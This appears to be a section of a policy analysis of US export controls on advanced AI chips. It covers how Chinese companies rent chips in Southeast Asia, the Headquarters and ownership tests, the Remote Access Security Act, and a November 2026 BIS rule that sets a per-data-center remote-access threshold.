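| Chips | In China's Location count? | Chinese by ownership or headquarters? | In the Access count for Chinese companies? |
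|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech: about 2,300 in Jakarta | No, Indonesia's | No, Indosat is Indonesian | Yes |
| ByteDance: 36,000 planned in Malaysia | No, Malaysia's | No, Aolani is the formal owner | Yes, as they go into service |
| Megaspeed: run for Alibaba in Johor | No, Malaysia's | Disputed | Yes, while Alibaba can use them |
| Megaspeed: allegedly moved to China | Yes, if the allegation is true | Depends on who holds them | Yes, if a Chinese company can use them |
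| Two Chinese companies' chips in Shanghai | Yes | Yes | Yes |

INF Tech and ByteDance arranged to use chips without owning them, so adding the chips that Chinese companies own abroad to the Location count would still leave out theirs. Only the Access count includes those chips, but a government would need the operators' customer records to calculate it.

### The Headquarters test

When the United States first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, the licence requirement depended mainly on where the chips were going. A Chinese company could generally buy them for a subsidiary's data center in Singapore without a licence. BIS closed that route in October 2023, in the same rule that created the ".z" categories. The new Headquarters test required a licence for sales anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

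Around 1 June 2026, the Trump administration announced that it was blocking sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China. In a statement from the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar welcomed the decision as closing a loophole. He argued that a Chinese company abroad should not be able to get chips that its parent is legally barred from buying.

The Diffusion Framework may explain why there was still a loophole to close even though the 2023 test already covered these sales. The framework's near-worldwide licence requirement made a separate one for Chinese subsidiaries largely redundant. When Commerce announced that it would not enforce the framework, exporters could argue that the requirement for those subsidiaries had lapsed too.

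Some such sales continued after the June decision. ByteDance and Tencent received H200 chips in August under licences that reportedly required most of the chips to stay outside the mainland. The administration was apparently blocking unlicensed sales but still allowing some licensed ones.

The Headquarters test applied to whoever bought or received the chips, not to whoever rented them. If ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary had ordered 1,000 Blackwell chips for a data center in Johor, the seller would have needed a licence, and BIS would have presumed against granting it. If Aolani had ordered the same chips for the same building and rented all of them to ByteDance, the test would not have applied, because Aolani is not headquartered in China.

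TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* calls remote access a central weakness of the controls. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, made the same point to Congress, arguing that "physical export controls" don't cover it. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centers that do a significant amount of remote-access business.

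China's national security laws, which Moolenaar cited in support of the June decision, bind ByteDance whether it rents chips or owns them. If those laws are the concern, they support counting chips by access, and the Headquarters test covers only part of the problem. Ownership still matters somewhat, because an owner can move or resell its chips, while a tenant loses access when the contract ends.

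### Tracing who owns what

Even for purchases, the Headquarters test works only if officials know where a company is really run. Megaspeed's corporate filings do little to settle that question. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report, describes what they contain:

- Megaspeed was incorporated in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023.
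- Its sole owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company incorporated in October 2023.
- The two companies list the same two officers, both Singapore citizens.
- Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024.

According to these filings, Megaspeed is a Singapore company with a Singapore parent. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traced its origins to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company. Tom's Hardware, reporting on the newspaper's investigation, adds that records linked Megaspeed's ownership to shell companies run from Shanghai. Chinese companies commonly base themselves in Singapore to reduce their exposure to tension with the United States, a practice known as "Singapore-washing".

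It is unclear when Alice Huang stopped running Megaspeed. According to media reports cited by Reuters, she left as managing director in November 2023, after eight months. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, and according to Bot Mutiny, she was chief executive when US agents interviewed her in June 2025. She may have left one post and later taken another. Someone applying the Headquarters test in early 2024 would still have had trouble finding out who was in charge.

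The US is investigating whether Megaspeed sent chips to China without a licence and whether it was itself Chinese in practice. If its real headquarters was in Shanghai, sellers would have needed licences for its advanced chips all along, even if no chip ever left Malaysia. In a count by headquarters, that one finding would reclassify $4 billion of hardware as Chinese. The Location count would not change, and the Access count would rise by less because it already included the chips that Megaspeed rented to Chinese customers.

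Lenders can have a claim on a company's chips without being listed as shareholders. In June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged certain IT and network equipment to Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, which could claim it if Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found from corporate records that the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. If the equipment includes AI chips and Speedmatrix defaults, Alibaba could go from renting the chips to owning them while they stay in the same place.

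Culper Research, a US short-seller, went further in May 2026, alleging that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases by sending billions of dollars through Apex. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so its claim needs independent support. The pledge shows a financial relationship between the companies, but not how much money passed between them.

Minority stakes raise a different problem, because the facts can be known and the answer still depends on the test. Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of the parent of Aivres, which sold the racks to Indosat and was due to supply ByteDance's cluster. Assuming that the parent owns all of Aivres, the main tests give these results:

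- **Headquarters test:** American, because a one-third shareholder is not normally an ultimate parent
- **50 percent threshold in the suspended Affiliates Rule:** not restricted because of Inspur's stake alone
- **10 percent ownership test in the SCALE Act:** an entity of concern

Under the SCALE Act, a rack of Blackwell chips in Aivres's California test laboratory would probably count as adversary hardware. The same rack would stop counting once Aivres sold it to an ordinary American customer. If Aivres sold it to Indosat instead, it would count again when INF Tech rented it.

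Officials can also make mistakes about location. BIS listed one of the blacklisted companies, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that it had no record of the company there, and Tan describes it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Anyone who used the US list to locate the company's chips could count them in the wrong country.

### Rental and smuggling

In a lawful rental, the chips are at the location declared in the export papers, the owner is entitled to have them, and the Chinese customer uses them over a network. Smuggling means sending chips to a country or buyer without the necessary licence, often by declaring a false destination or customer. A Beijing laboratory that rents chips in Johor is not smuggling them, although people sometimes use "diversion" for both practices.

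Singapore has investigated several cases of possible smuggling. In March 2025, its home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia probably contained Nvidia chips, but that he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Singapore has also investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, which would contain 7,336 chips if each held eight.

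Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute fraud. Its police therefore have a reason to pursue a false customs declaration but not an openly declared rental to a Chinese company. Malaysia's trade ministry made a similar distinction in November 2026, when it began working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any of its chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

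Rental and smuggling also distort the counts in different ways. Suppose an exporter sends 1,000 chips to a company in Johor. The company rents 200 to a Malaysian bank and 600 to a laboratory in Beijing, and secretly sends the other 200 to a buyer in Shanghai. (This example is invented.)

| Chips | Country in the shipment records | Country in a correct Location count | In the Access count for Chinese companies? |
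|---|---|---|---|
| 200 rented to the bank | Malaysia | Malaysia | No |
| 600 rented to the laboratory | Malaysia | Malaysia | Yes |
| 200 smuggled to Shanghai | Malaysia | China | Yes |

The shipment records list all 1,000 chips under Malaysia and none under China. A correct Location count for China is 200, and the Access count for Chinese companies is 800. The records list the rented chips under Malaysia, where they are installed, which is correct for a Location count. But they also list the smuggled chips under Malaysia, although those chips are in China.

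Fixing the two gaps takes different evidence. The company in Johor has contracts, invoices and login records for the 600 rented chips, so a government could require it to report those chips. It has every reason to hide the other 200, so officials would have to inspect the data center, track the chips' locations, or compare imports with the chips that are running, as Bloomberg did for Megaspeed.

That comparison can lead to double counting. Suppose investigators find only 700 of the 800 chips still in Johor, because the laboratory is renting the other 100 at a site they don't know about. They would estimate that 300 chips had been smuggled. If another office added the 600 chips in the rental contracts, the Chinese total would come to 900, with 100 chips counted as both smuggled and rented. Using Megaspeed's accounts could cause the same error, because any of its chips that investigators can't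 find could be in China or in a Southeast Asian data center, used by a Chinese customer. To avoid this, investigators would have to match individual chips to the rental contracts, for example by serial number.

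## The Remote Access Security Act and whether renting is exporting

INF Tech and ByteDance could rent chips that they could not freely buy because US export law mainly controls the movement of items. A laboratory in Beijing can log in to a server in Johor without moving it. The main statute for items with both civilian and military uses, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, according to *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

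### The 2009 opinion on cloud computing

BIS took its position on rented computing long before companies rented AI chips in large numbers. When a company asked whether the export rules covered cloud services, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sent controlled software or unpublished manuals to the user, that would be an export, but only of the software or manuals.

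BIS added that a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality and was not the exporter of any results the customer took away. The customer got the main benefit of that export, but a customer abroad could not be the exporter either, because the EAR defines an exporter as a person in the United States. On that reasoning, a foreign laboratory could apparently train a model on chips in Virginia and download it without anyone being the exporter.

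A US person did, however, need a licence for any service they knew would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the service would do so, but the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running.

The opinion also considered an existing licence exception that let exporters ship computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud where a job could run on many machines at once and nobody could tell which. That was reasonable for the clouds of 2009, but it fits AI training badly. INF Tech's chips, for example, are in 32 particular racks, and the operator presumably knows which ones.

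BIS kept to its position in a second opinion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014), about online stores whose customers run software on the seller's servers without downloading it. Its list of *Advisory Opinions* (Bureau of Industry and Security) also includes a 2011 opinion on cloud computing and "deemed exports". A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the EAR treats as an export to that person's country. Export law can therefore treat access as an export when the foreigner gains knowledge, but it had no similar rule for the use of a machine.

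### What BIS added in May 2025

On 13 May 2025, the day Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Framework, BIS updated these opinions for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists activities that may need a licence when they help train AI models for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country:

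- exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them for such training
- transferring chips that a provider already has, which includes a change in their end use or end user
- any support or service by a US person for such training

The item on transfers came closest to treating a rental as a controlled act, because a chip's end user can change while the chip stays in its rack. But all three items applied only if the person involved knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. So a provider in Johor could still rent 10,000 chips to a Beijing laboratory to train a commercial chatbot. The statement also did not cover running finished models.

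BIS warned companies against willful ignorance and said it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if they had broken no rule. In companion guidance, BIS told exporters to look harder at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. Ten megawatts can power roughly 7,000 H100s, including cooling. Exceeding that threshold was a warning sign but did not by itself mean a data center needed a licence.

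BIS has also used its power over shipments to influence remote access. Its January 2026 rule on the H200 requires buyers to screen their customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, according to the Federal Register text. This works only for chips that haven't shipped yet, because BIS can't add a condition to the licence for a server that has already been delivered.

The Headquarters test covered buyers of chips but not renters. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that the licence requirement for those buyers had applied since 17 November 2023.

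### What H.R. 2683 would change

ECRA lets the government control the movement of items and certain activities of US persons, such as support for foreign weapons programmes. H.R. 2683, the *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress), would also let it control foreign persons' remote access to items under US jurisdiction. Most of the bill inserts "remote access" next to "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" in ECRA's provisions on licensing, enforcement and penalties.

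The bill defines remote access almost exactly as the SCALE Act does, with the same conditions about the user's state of mind and the Secretary's finding of a serious risk.

With this power, BIS could require Aolani to get a licence before letting ByteDance use the cluster in Malaysia, even though Aolani is not American and the chips may already be there. BIS could refuse the licence, or limit the number of chips or the kind of work. The enforcement provisions cover gaining access and providing it. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval.

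The Remote Access Security Act lets BIS restrict remote access to controlled chips but does not require it to. If the Secretary made no finding of risk, Chinese companies could rent the chips as before. FDD Action, a group that lobbies for a hard line on China, therefore overstates the bill's effect in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) when it writes that adversaries "can no longer reach" controlled chips.

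The bill as introduced (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025) had no such finding and no condition about the user's state of mind. It would also have let Commerce add "any other form of access" by regulation. The finding probably changes less than it seems to, because BIS would have had to write a rule either way.

Four senators, two from each party, introduced a Senate version (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025) in December 2025. It is considerably narrower:

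| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person's | That of the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies based or headquartered there, their subsidiaries, and people under those governments' jurisdiction |
| Through what | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
| To which items | Anything under US jurisdiction | Items on the US control list |
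| From where | Anywhere but the item's location | The same, but only from outside the United States |
| Risk finding | The use "could pose" a serious risk | The use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| End date | None | 10 years after enactment |

If a Chinese company's engineer in California logged in to chips in Virginia, only the House bill would apply. The wording on risk may matter more, because requiring that a use "has demonstrated" a serious risk could make Commerce wait for evidence of harm, whereas "could pose" lets it act on a forecast.

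Even without the House bill's broader wording, the administration has restricted remote use of some finished models. In 2026 it limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities, according to American Action Forum.

### The House vote and the Senate

The House passed H.R. 2683 by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 51 to 0. No one spoke against it in the floor debate, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). One co-sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the bill covered "foreign persons of concern" from four countries, but that limit is in the Senate bill, and the House text covered any foreign person.

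The Senate received the bill and referred it to its Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. Another tracker, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, dates the last action to 13 January. An earlier *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) reached the same committee in September 2024 but never became law.

In June 2026 the bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, offered the same text as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), for the annual defence bill. In July Chow reported three candidate measures for that bill, apparently the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts, which would leave out Lawler's. But according to Chris McGuire, the December defence text would make Commerce require licences for remote access, while H.R. 2683 only allows it to. Like the SCALE Act, H.R. 2683 will lapse if it does not pass before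 the current Congress ends.

### The case for treating access like possession

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, argued in the House debate that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Lawler and Baumgartner made similar arguments, as did Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, when he introduced a related bill in June.

They argue that a laboratory needs computing time to train a model, whether it rents the chips or buys them. Suppose a training run takes 10,000 H100s for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours. Renting at an assumed $2 per chip-hour costs $48 million, while buying the chips at an assumed $30,000 each costs $300 million. Either way, the laboratory gets about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations and the same model. For a single run, renting may be the better choice.

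The laboratory also keeps the model after the lease ends. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes.

Owning chips still has advantages over renting them, because the owner can keep training new models without anyone's permission. A laboratory that loses its lease still has its model but needs other hardware to run it for customers. Renting is therefore equivalent to possession while the lease lasts, which is a good reason to count rented chips, but only until the lease ends.

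Huizenga's principle can justify permitting rentals as well as restricting them. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to license some H200 sales to China. If the rule for renting should match the rule for buying, Chinese companies should be able to rent H200s under similar conditions.

### The case for renting

Moolenaar was an original co-sponsor of H.R. 2683 in April 2025, but four months later he recommended cloud rentals as a safer alternative to chip sales. The two positions are compatible because a government that can require licenses for rentals can also approve them.

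Supporters of renting can point out that a provider can monitor its tenant. The provider knows how many chips the tenant has and for how long, so it can work out the largest model the tenant could have trained. But it usually doesn't know what the model is for, which is the deciding factor in the May 2025 statement. Providers may also hesitate to report what they do notice. Gottheimer and Moolenaar's Cloud Security Act would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, and Gottheimer said it would give them "legal clarity", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A provider would still have to choose to report a paying customer.

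A provider can also cut off a tenant's access, whereas a seller cannot do this once the chips are delivered. If the provider did so on day 60 of the 100-day run, a laboratory that had been saving copies of its progress elsewhere would lose little finished work, but it would need to find 10,000 other chips for the remaining 40 days, which is a serious penalty while chips are scarce. Khawam reports that Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, objected to the H200 rule partly because buyers can redirect chips once they are inside China. Rented chips are harder to redirect as long as the provider is honest. Their other objection, that the likely buyers have ties to China's military, applies equally to tenants.

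But the US government can't itself switch off a cluster in Malaysia. It needs legal authority over the company that runs the cluster, which H.R. 2683 would provide. The ability to monitor renters and cut them off is therefore a good reason not to ban all rentals, and a better reason to pass the bill.

David Sacks made the argument about dependence for chip sales, but it fits rentals better, because a company that rents out chips has more leverage over its customers than one that sells them. The dependence may not last, however. Khawam describes Beijing as reluctant to rely on a supply chain that Washington has shown it will use as a weapon. A Chinese lab could rent Nvidia chips for as long as it had to, then switch to Huawei's when they were good enough.

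The remaining objection is lost revenue. American Action Forum warns that export controls raise costs for US companies and that foreign suppliers can fill the gap when other countries' rules are looser. This is less of a danger for cloud computing than for most goods, because the House bill applies to the chip, whatever the provider's nationality. A Malaysian provider with Nvidia chips would need the same licence as Amazon. The bill wouldn't cover clouds built on chips outside US jurisdiction, but there are few of those so far. Nvidia might sell fewer chips to companies like Aolani, but while demand exceeds supply, it could probably sell them to someone else. It would lose more revenue if there were a glut.

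### Why the power to license access doesn't produce a count

H.R. 2683 lets BIS require a licence for remote access. It does not limit how much computing power Chinese companies may rent, or require Commerce to add up what they do rent. To produce an Access count, BIS would also have to choose a unit and a date, and decide how to treat chips that several customers share.

Adding up the licences would miscount the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Suppose BIS lets three Singapore providers each rent up to 4,000 chips to the same Beijing laboratory. The laboratory uses 4,000 chips at one provider until June, moves to another in July and never uses the third. The licences add up to 12,000 chips, although the laboratory never had more than 4,000 at a time. The licences would also omit chips that Chinese companies own abroad and use on site, and rentals that BIS had exempted.

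The power to require licences for remote access would still make a count easier. Under the 2009 opinion, providers have no duty to ask who their customers are, so nobody has to keep the records that an Access count needs. A licence requirement would force providers to find out which customers were Chinese, and BIS could make them report the number of chips and the dates. BIS regulated remote access without waiting for Congress, and the rule it issued in November 2026 includes a quantity.

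## The November 2026 rule: a remote-access threshold for each data center

Since 19 November 2026, anyone sending advanced AI chips abroad has needed a US licence if they know the chips are going to a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the requirement in a new section of the Export Administration Regulations, 744.24. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls it a "logical extension" of the licence requirement for selling such chips to Chinese companies.

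Remote access above 12,000,000 TPP requires a licence. BIS applies that threshold to each data center, or to several together if they work as one, not to each Chinese company or to China as a whole. The rule therefore requires someone to do a small Access count at every site, but nobody has to add the counts together.

### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

Dividing by the H100's TPP gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

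A licence is required only above the threshold, so a data center could provide 757 H100s without one. The 758th would bring the total to 12,000,656. The table repeats this calculation for newer Nvidia chips, using their published speeds without sparsity.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips without a licence | Most whole machines without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 servers of 8 |
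| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 servers of 8 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks of 72 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 2 racks of 72 |

The GB300 is no faster than the GB200 at 8 bits, but its TPP is higher because it is faster at 4 bits and BIS uses the highest figure at any bit length. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Nvidia has announced one 4-bit speed for training and a higher one for running models. A rack of 72 Rubin chips comes to about 10.1 million TPP at the training speed and 14.4 million at the higher speed, so whether one rack exceeds the threshold depends on which speed is used.

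The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is very low for an AI data center. It equals about 757 H100s, which draw about 1.1 megawatts with cooling. In May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. The Diffusion Framework would have let most buyers order more than twice the threshold every year without a licence. INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta come to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips in Malaysia come to about 1.44 billion TPP, or 120 times the threshold.

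A laboratory can still do useful work below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. At that rate, 757 H100s could train V3 in about five months. But V3 is now two years old, and those chips would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the Diffusion Framework's training restriction began.

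The rule covers the chips and computers in categories 3A090 and 4A090 and the related ".z" categories, but Morrison Foerster notes that it leaves out stand-alone high-bandwidth memory, which the SCALE Act's definition includes. The new section doesn't cover chips that fall just short of 3A090, such as the H20, no matter how many a Chinese company rents.

### Whose use a data center has to add up

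The new section extends the Headquarters test from buyers to tenants, so ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese. The San Francisco start-up whose founder is a Chinese citizen does not count as Chinese under this test, although it is an entity of concern under the SCALE Act.

The test covers computing power that a data center provides "to or for" such a company, directly or indirectly. If a Singapore reseller leases 2,000 H100s and passes them on to a Beijing laboratory, the laboratory has indirect access. If a Malaysian contractor trains a model on the laboratory's behalf, the contractor is using the chips "for" the laboratory, even though no one in Beijing logs in.

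"Provide" is also a better word for counting than the SCALE Act's "accessible", because it probably excludes chips that a Chinese company could rent but hasn't. People would not ordinarily say that a data center with 3,000 unrented chips provides them to anyone.

A more important question is whether the computing power used by different Chinese tenants is added together. Suppose a data center rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Together they use 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold, but each uses only 7.9 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the test in one place as access for "an entity" and in another as supply to "companies". The word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests adding them, and so does Morrison Foerster's advice that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm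 also lists the aggregation method among the main issues that companies should consider raising in comments to BIS, due by 19 January 2027.

Operators with several sites have to consider which of them are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites whose networks let them pool resources, spread work between them and copy data, so that they operate as one. If a provider runs two buildings in Johor as one system and rents 400 H100s in each to Chinese customers, the total is 800, which is over the threshold. Two buildings that only share an owner would not be linked under this description.

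### How a hardware rule reaches remote use

BIS based the rule on its existing power over the movement and use of hardware, because it lacked the power over remote access itself that the Remote Access Security Act would give it. The section therefore requires a licence for exports, reexports and transfers of chips, but not for logging in. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) is slightly inaccurate when it says that the rule treats remote access as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, more carefully describes the rule as materially narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

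An invented provider in Frankfurt shows how the requirement works over time. The example assumes that BIS adds the Chinese tenants together.

1. **January:** A server maker ships the provider 5,000 H100s. All of its customers are European, so the new section requires no licence.
2. **April:** The provider rents 600 of the chips to a Beijing laboratory. That is 9.5 million TPP, still below the threshold.
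3. **July:** A Shanghai company asks for 200 more, which would bring the total to 12.7 million. The provider now needs a licence, although no chip is going to leave its rack.
4. **October:** The provider orders 1,000 new chips for a German carmaker. If it went ahead in July, the server maker now needs a licence too.

The server maker's duty in January depends on its "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. If the provider had signed the Beijing laboratory as its main customer before ordering the chips, and the server maker knew it, the first shipment would have needed a licence. BIS also requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them.

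The July step relies on the idea that a chip can be "transferred" without moving. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, and it requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original export. The provider would therefore need a licence even if it had bought the chips second-hand from another German company.

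The October step probably accounts for most of the rule's effect. BIS describes the control as covering chips destined for a data center that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies, and does not limit it to the chips those companies will use. Under that wording, renting 800 chips to Chinese tenants creates a licence requirement for every later shipment to the site. A provider with a few Chinese customers therefore has a strong reason to drop them or move them to a separate building.

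Export law usually exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that reexporters can't use this exemption once they know of a restricted end use, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove them from the control.

Relying on hardware leaves a gap because some chips never leave the United States. Delivering chips from California to Virginia is neither an export nor an in-country transfer, which means a transfer within a foreign country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A Beijing laboratory could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence, but not in Frankfurt. The difference is partly justified because American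 authorities can reach a data center in Virginia much more easily. But they would have to know what the laboratory was doing, and the laboratory could download its model at any time. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap.

### What an applicant can expect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case. In January 2026, it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' own purchases outside China. If both policies apply as written, ByteDance would face a presumption of denial if it bought 1,000 Blackwell chips for a building in Malaysia, but the building's owner would get case-by-case review to rent ByteDance the same chips there. BIS describes the rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments. The two are closer than before, but renting is still easier than buying.

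There is a reasonable case for treating rentals differently from sales, since a provider can end a rental but a seller can't take back a chip. BIS could also attach conditions to licences, such as a maximum number of chips or regular reports on how the tenant uses them. But the rule doesn't cap the total that BIS may license, so if BIS approved every application, Chinese companies could rent as much as before.

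### Rentals that began before the rule

A data center that was already above the threshold before the rule was published has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to keep serving its Chinese customers. Otherwise, it may "face future export restrictions".

Refusing future chip shipments is an unusual penalty for breaking a licence rule, which more often leads to fines or prosecution. One explanation is that under an existing rental, the same tenant will be using the same chips for the same purpose before and after 17 February, so it is hard to identify a transfer for BIS to license. BIS can refuse the data center's next shipment without identifying one. For a provider that replaces its chips every few years, losing access to new ones may be worse than a fine.

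The rule also includes statements about whether earlier deployments of this kind were lawful, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". If renting a large cluster to a Chinese company already required a licence, a provider could owe penalties for business it did in 2025, whereas a new requirement would apply only from now on.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has at least one argument based on the wording of the rules. It says that existing rules already required a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for entities headquartered in" China. Indosat bought racks after its supplier had found INF Tech to use them, so the chips were arguably for INF Tech.

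But BIS had told companies otherwise for more than fifteen years. Neither its 2009 opinion on cloud computing nor its May 2025 statement treated an ordinary commercial rental as needing a licence. Wiley concludes that before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would need a licence. BIS also calls the control "new", which is hard to reconcile with the view that it was already in force.

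The providers seem to have the better argument if they bought chips openly and rented them under ordinary contracts. Their position is much weaker if the buyer was secretly under Chinese control, because then the old Headquarters test already applied to the purchase.

### Can anyone recognise a recommender cluster?

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. It cited online retailers and social media companies as examples, and reasoned that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. Under the exemption, companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba don't need a licence for what may be a large part of their overseas computing.

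A cluster's hardware doesn't show whether it runs recommender systems or trains language models. Both kinds of work run on the same Nvidia chips, and an operator can switch between them by loading different software.

How the chips are used gives better evidence. When a system answers requests from app users, its load rises and falls with the time of day, and each answer takes a fraction of a second. Training a large language model keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks. An operator could probably tell these two apart from power draw and network traffic alone. It would have more trouble identifying recommender training, which companies repeat often as users' behaviour changes. Some newer recommenders use much the same type of neural network as language models, so their training would look similar from outside.

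A provider that wanted to be sure would have to inspect its tenant's software. Tenants would resist that, so in practice the exemption will probably depend on what the tenant declares. A tenant could also declare its use honestly in March and use the cluster for something else in June. That change would end the exemption, but the provider might not notice.

Mixed use is likely to be common. TechRepublic relays a South China Morning Post report that ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, if the United States allowed the sales. The report attributed the increase in spending to demand from TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin, the cloud business Volcano Engine and ByteDance's language models. The two video apps rely on recommendation systems, while a cloud business rents out chips for almost any use.

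The exemption may not help much with the planned cluster in Malaysia. If BIS subtracts the exempt use and counts the rest, ByteDance could use only 300 of the 36,000 chips for other purposes without a licence. It would almost certainly need more than that to carry out its plans for research and for customers worldwide.

### Renting from many providers

A Chinese company can stay below the threshold by spreading its rentals across unlinked data centers. If a Beijing laboratory rents 300 GB200 chips from each of 20 unrelated providers with no other Chinese tenants, it can use 6,000 chips totaling 240 million TPP. That is 20 times the threshold, but no provider needs a licence.

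| Chips wanted | Unlinked data centers needed at 300 chips each |
|---|---|
| 2,304 (INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta) | 8 |
| 6,000 | 20 |
| 36,000 (ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia) | 120 |

Finding 120 providers would be hard, although finding eight would not. Each provider would need a separate contract and security check, and if the rule counts tenants together, other Chinese companies would be competing for the same allowance at every site.

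The maximum for all Chinese companies combined is the number of unlinked data centers multiplied by 12,000,000 TPP. If all 775 existing and planned projects in Richardson and colleagues' data were unlinked and provided 757 H100s each to Chinese tenants, the total would be about 587,000, not far below the 670,000 H100-equivalents that IAPS cited for possible Chinese rentals. The real total would be much lower because many of these projects are only plans, others have few or no AI chips, and large cloud companies link their sites. But BIS set the threshold without choosing a combined maximum, which rises whenever someone builds another unlinked data center.

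By splitting its rentals, the laboratory loses the ability to run one large training job efficiently, because the 20 separate clusters don't have fast links between them. Researchers have developed methods for training across distant sites that exchange results less often, though they are somewhat less efficient. If the laboratory connected its clusters this way, it isn't clear that the data centers would count as "linked", because the laboratory's own software would connect them and the providers might not know of each other.

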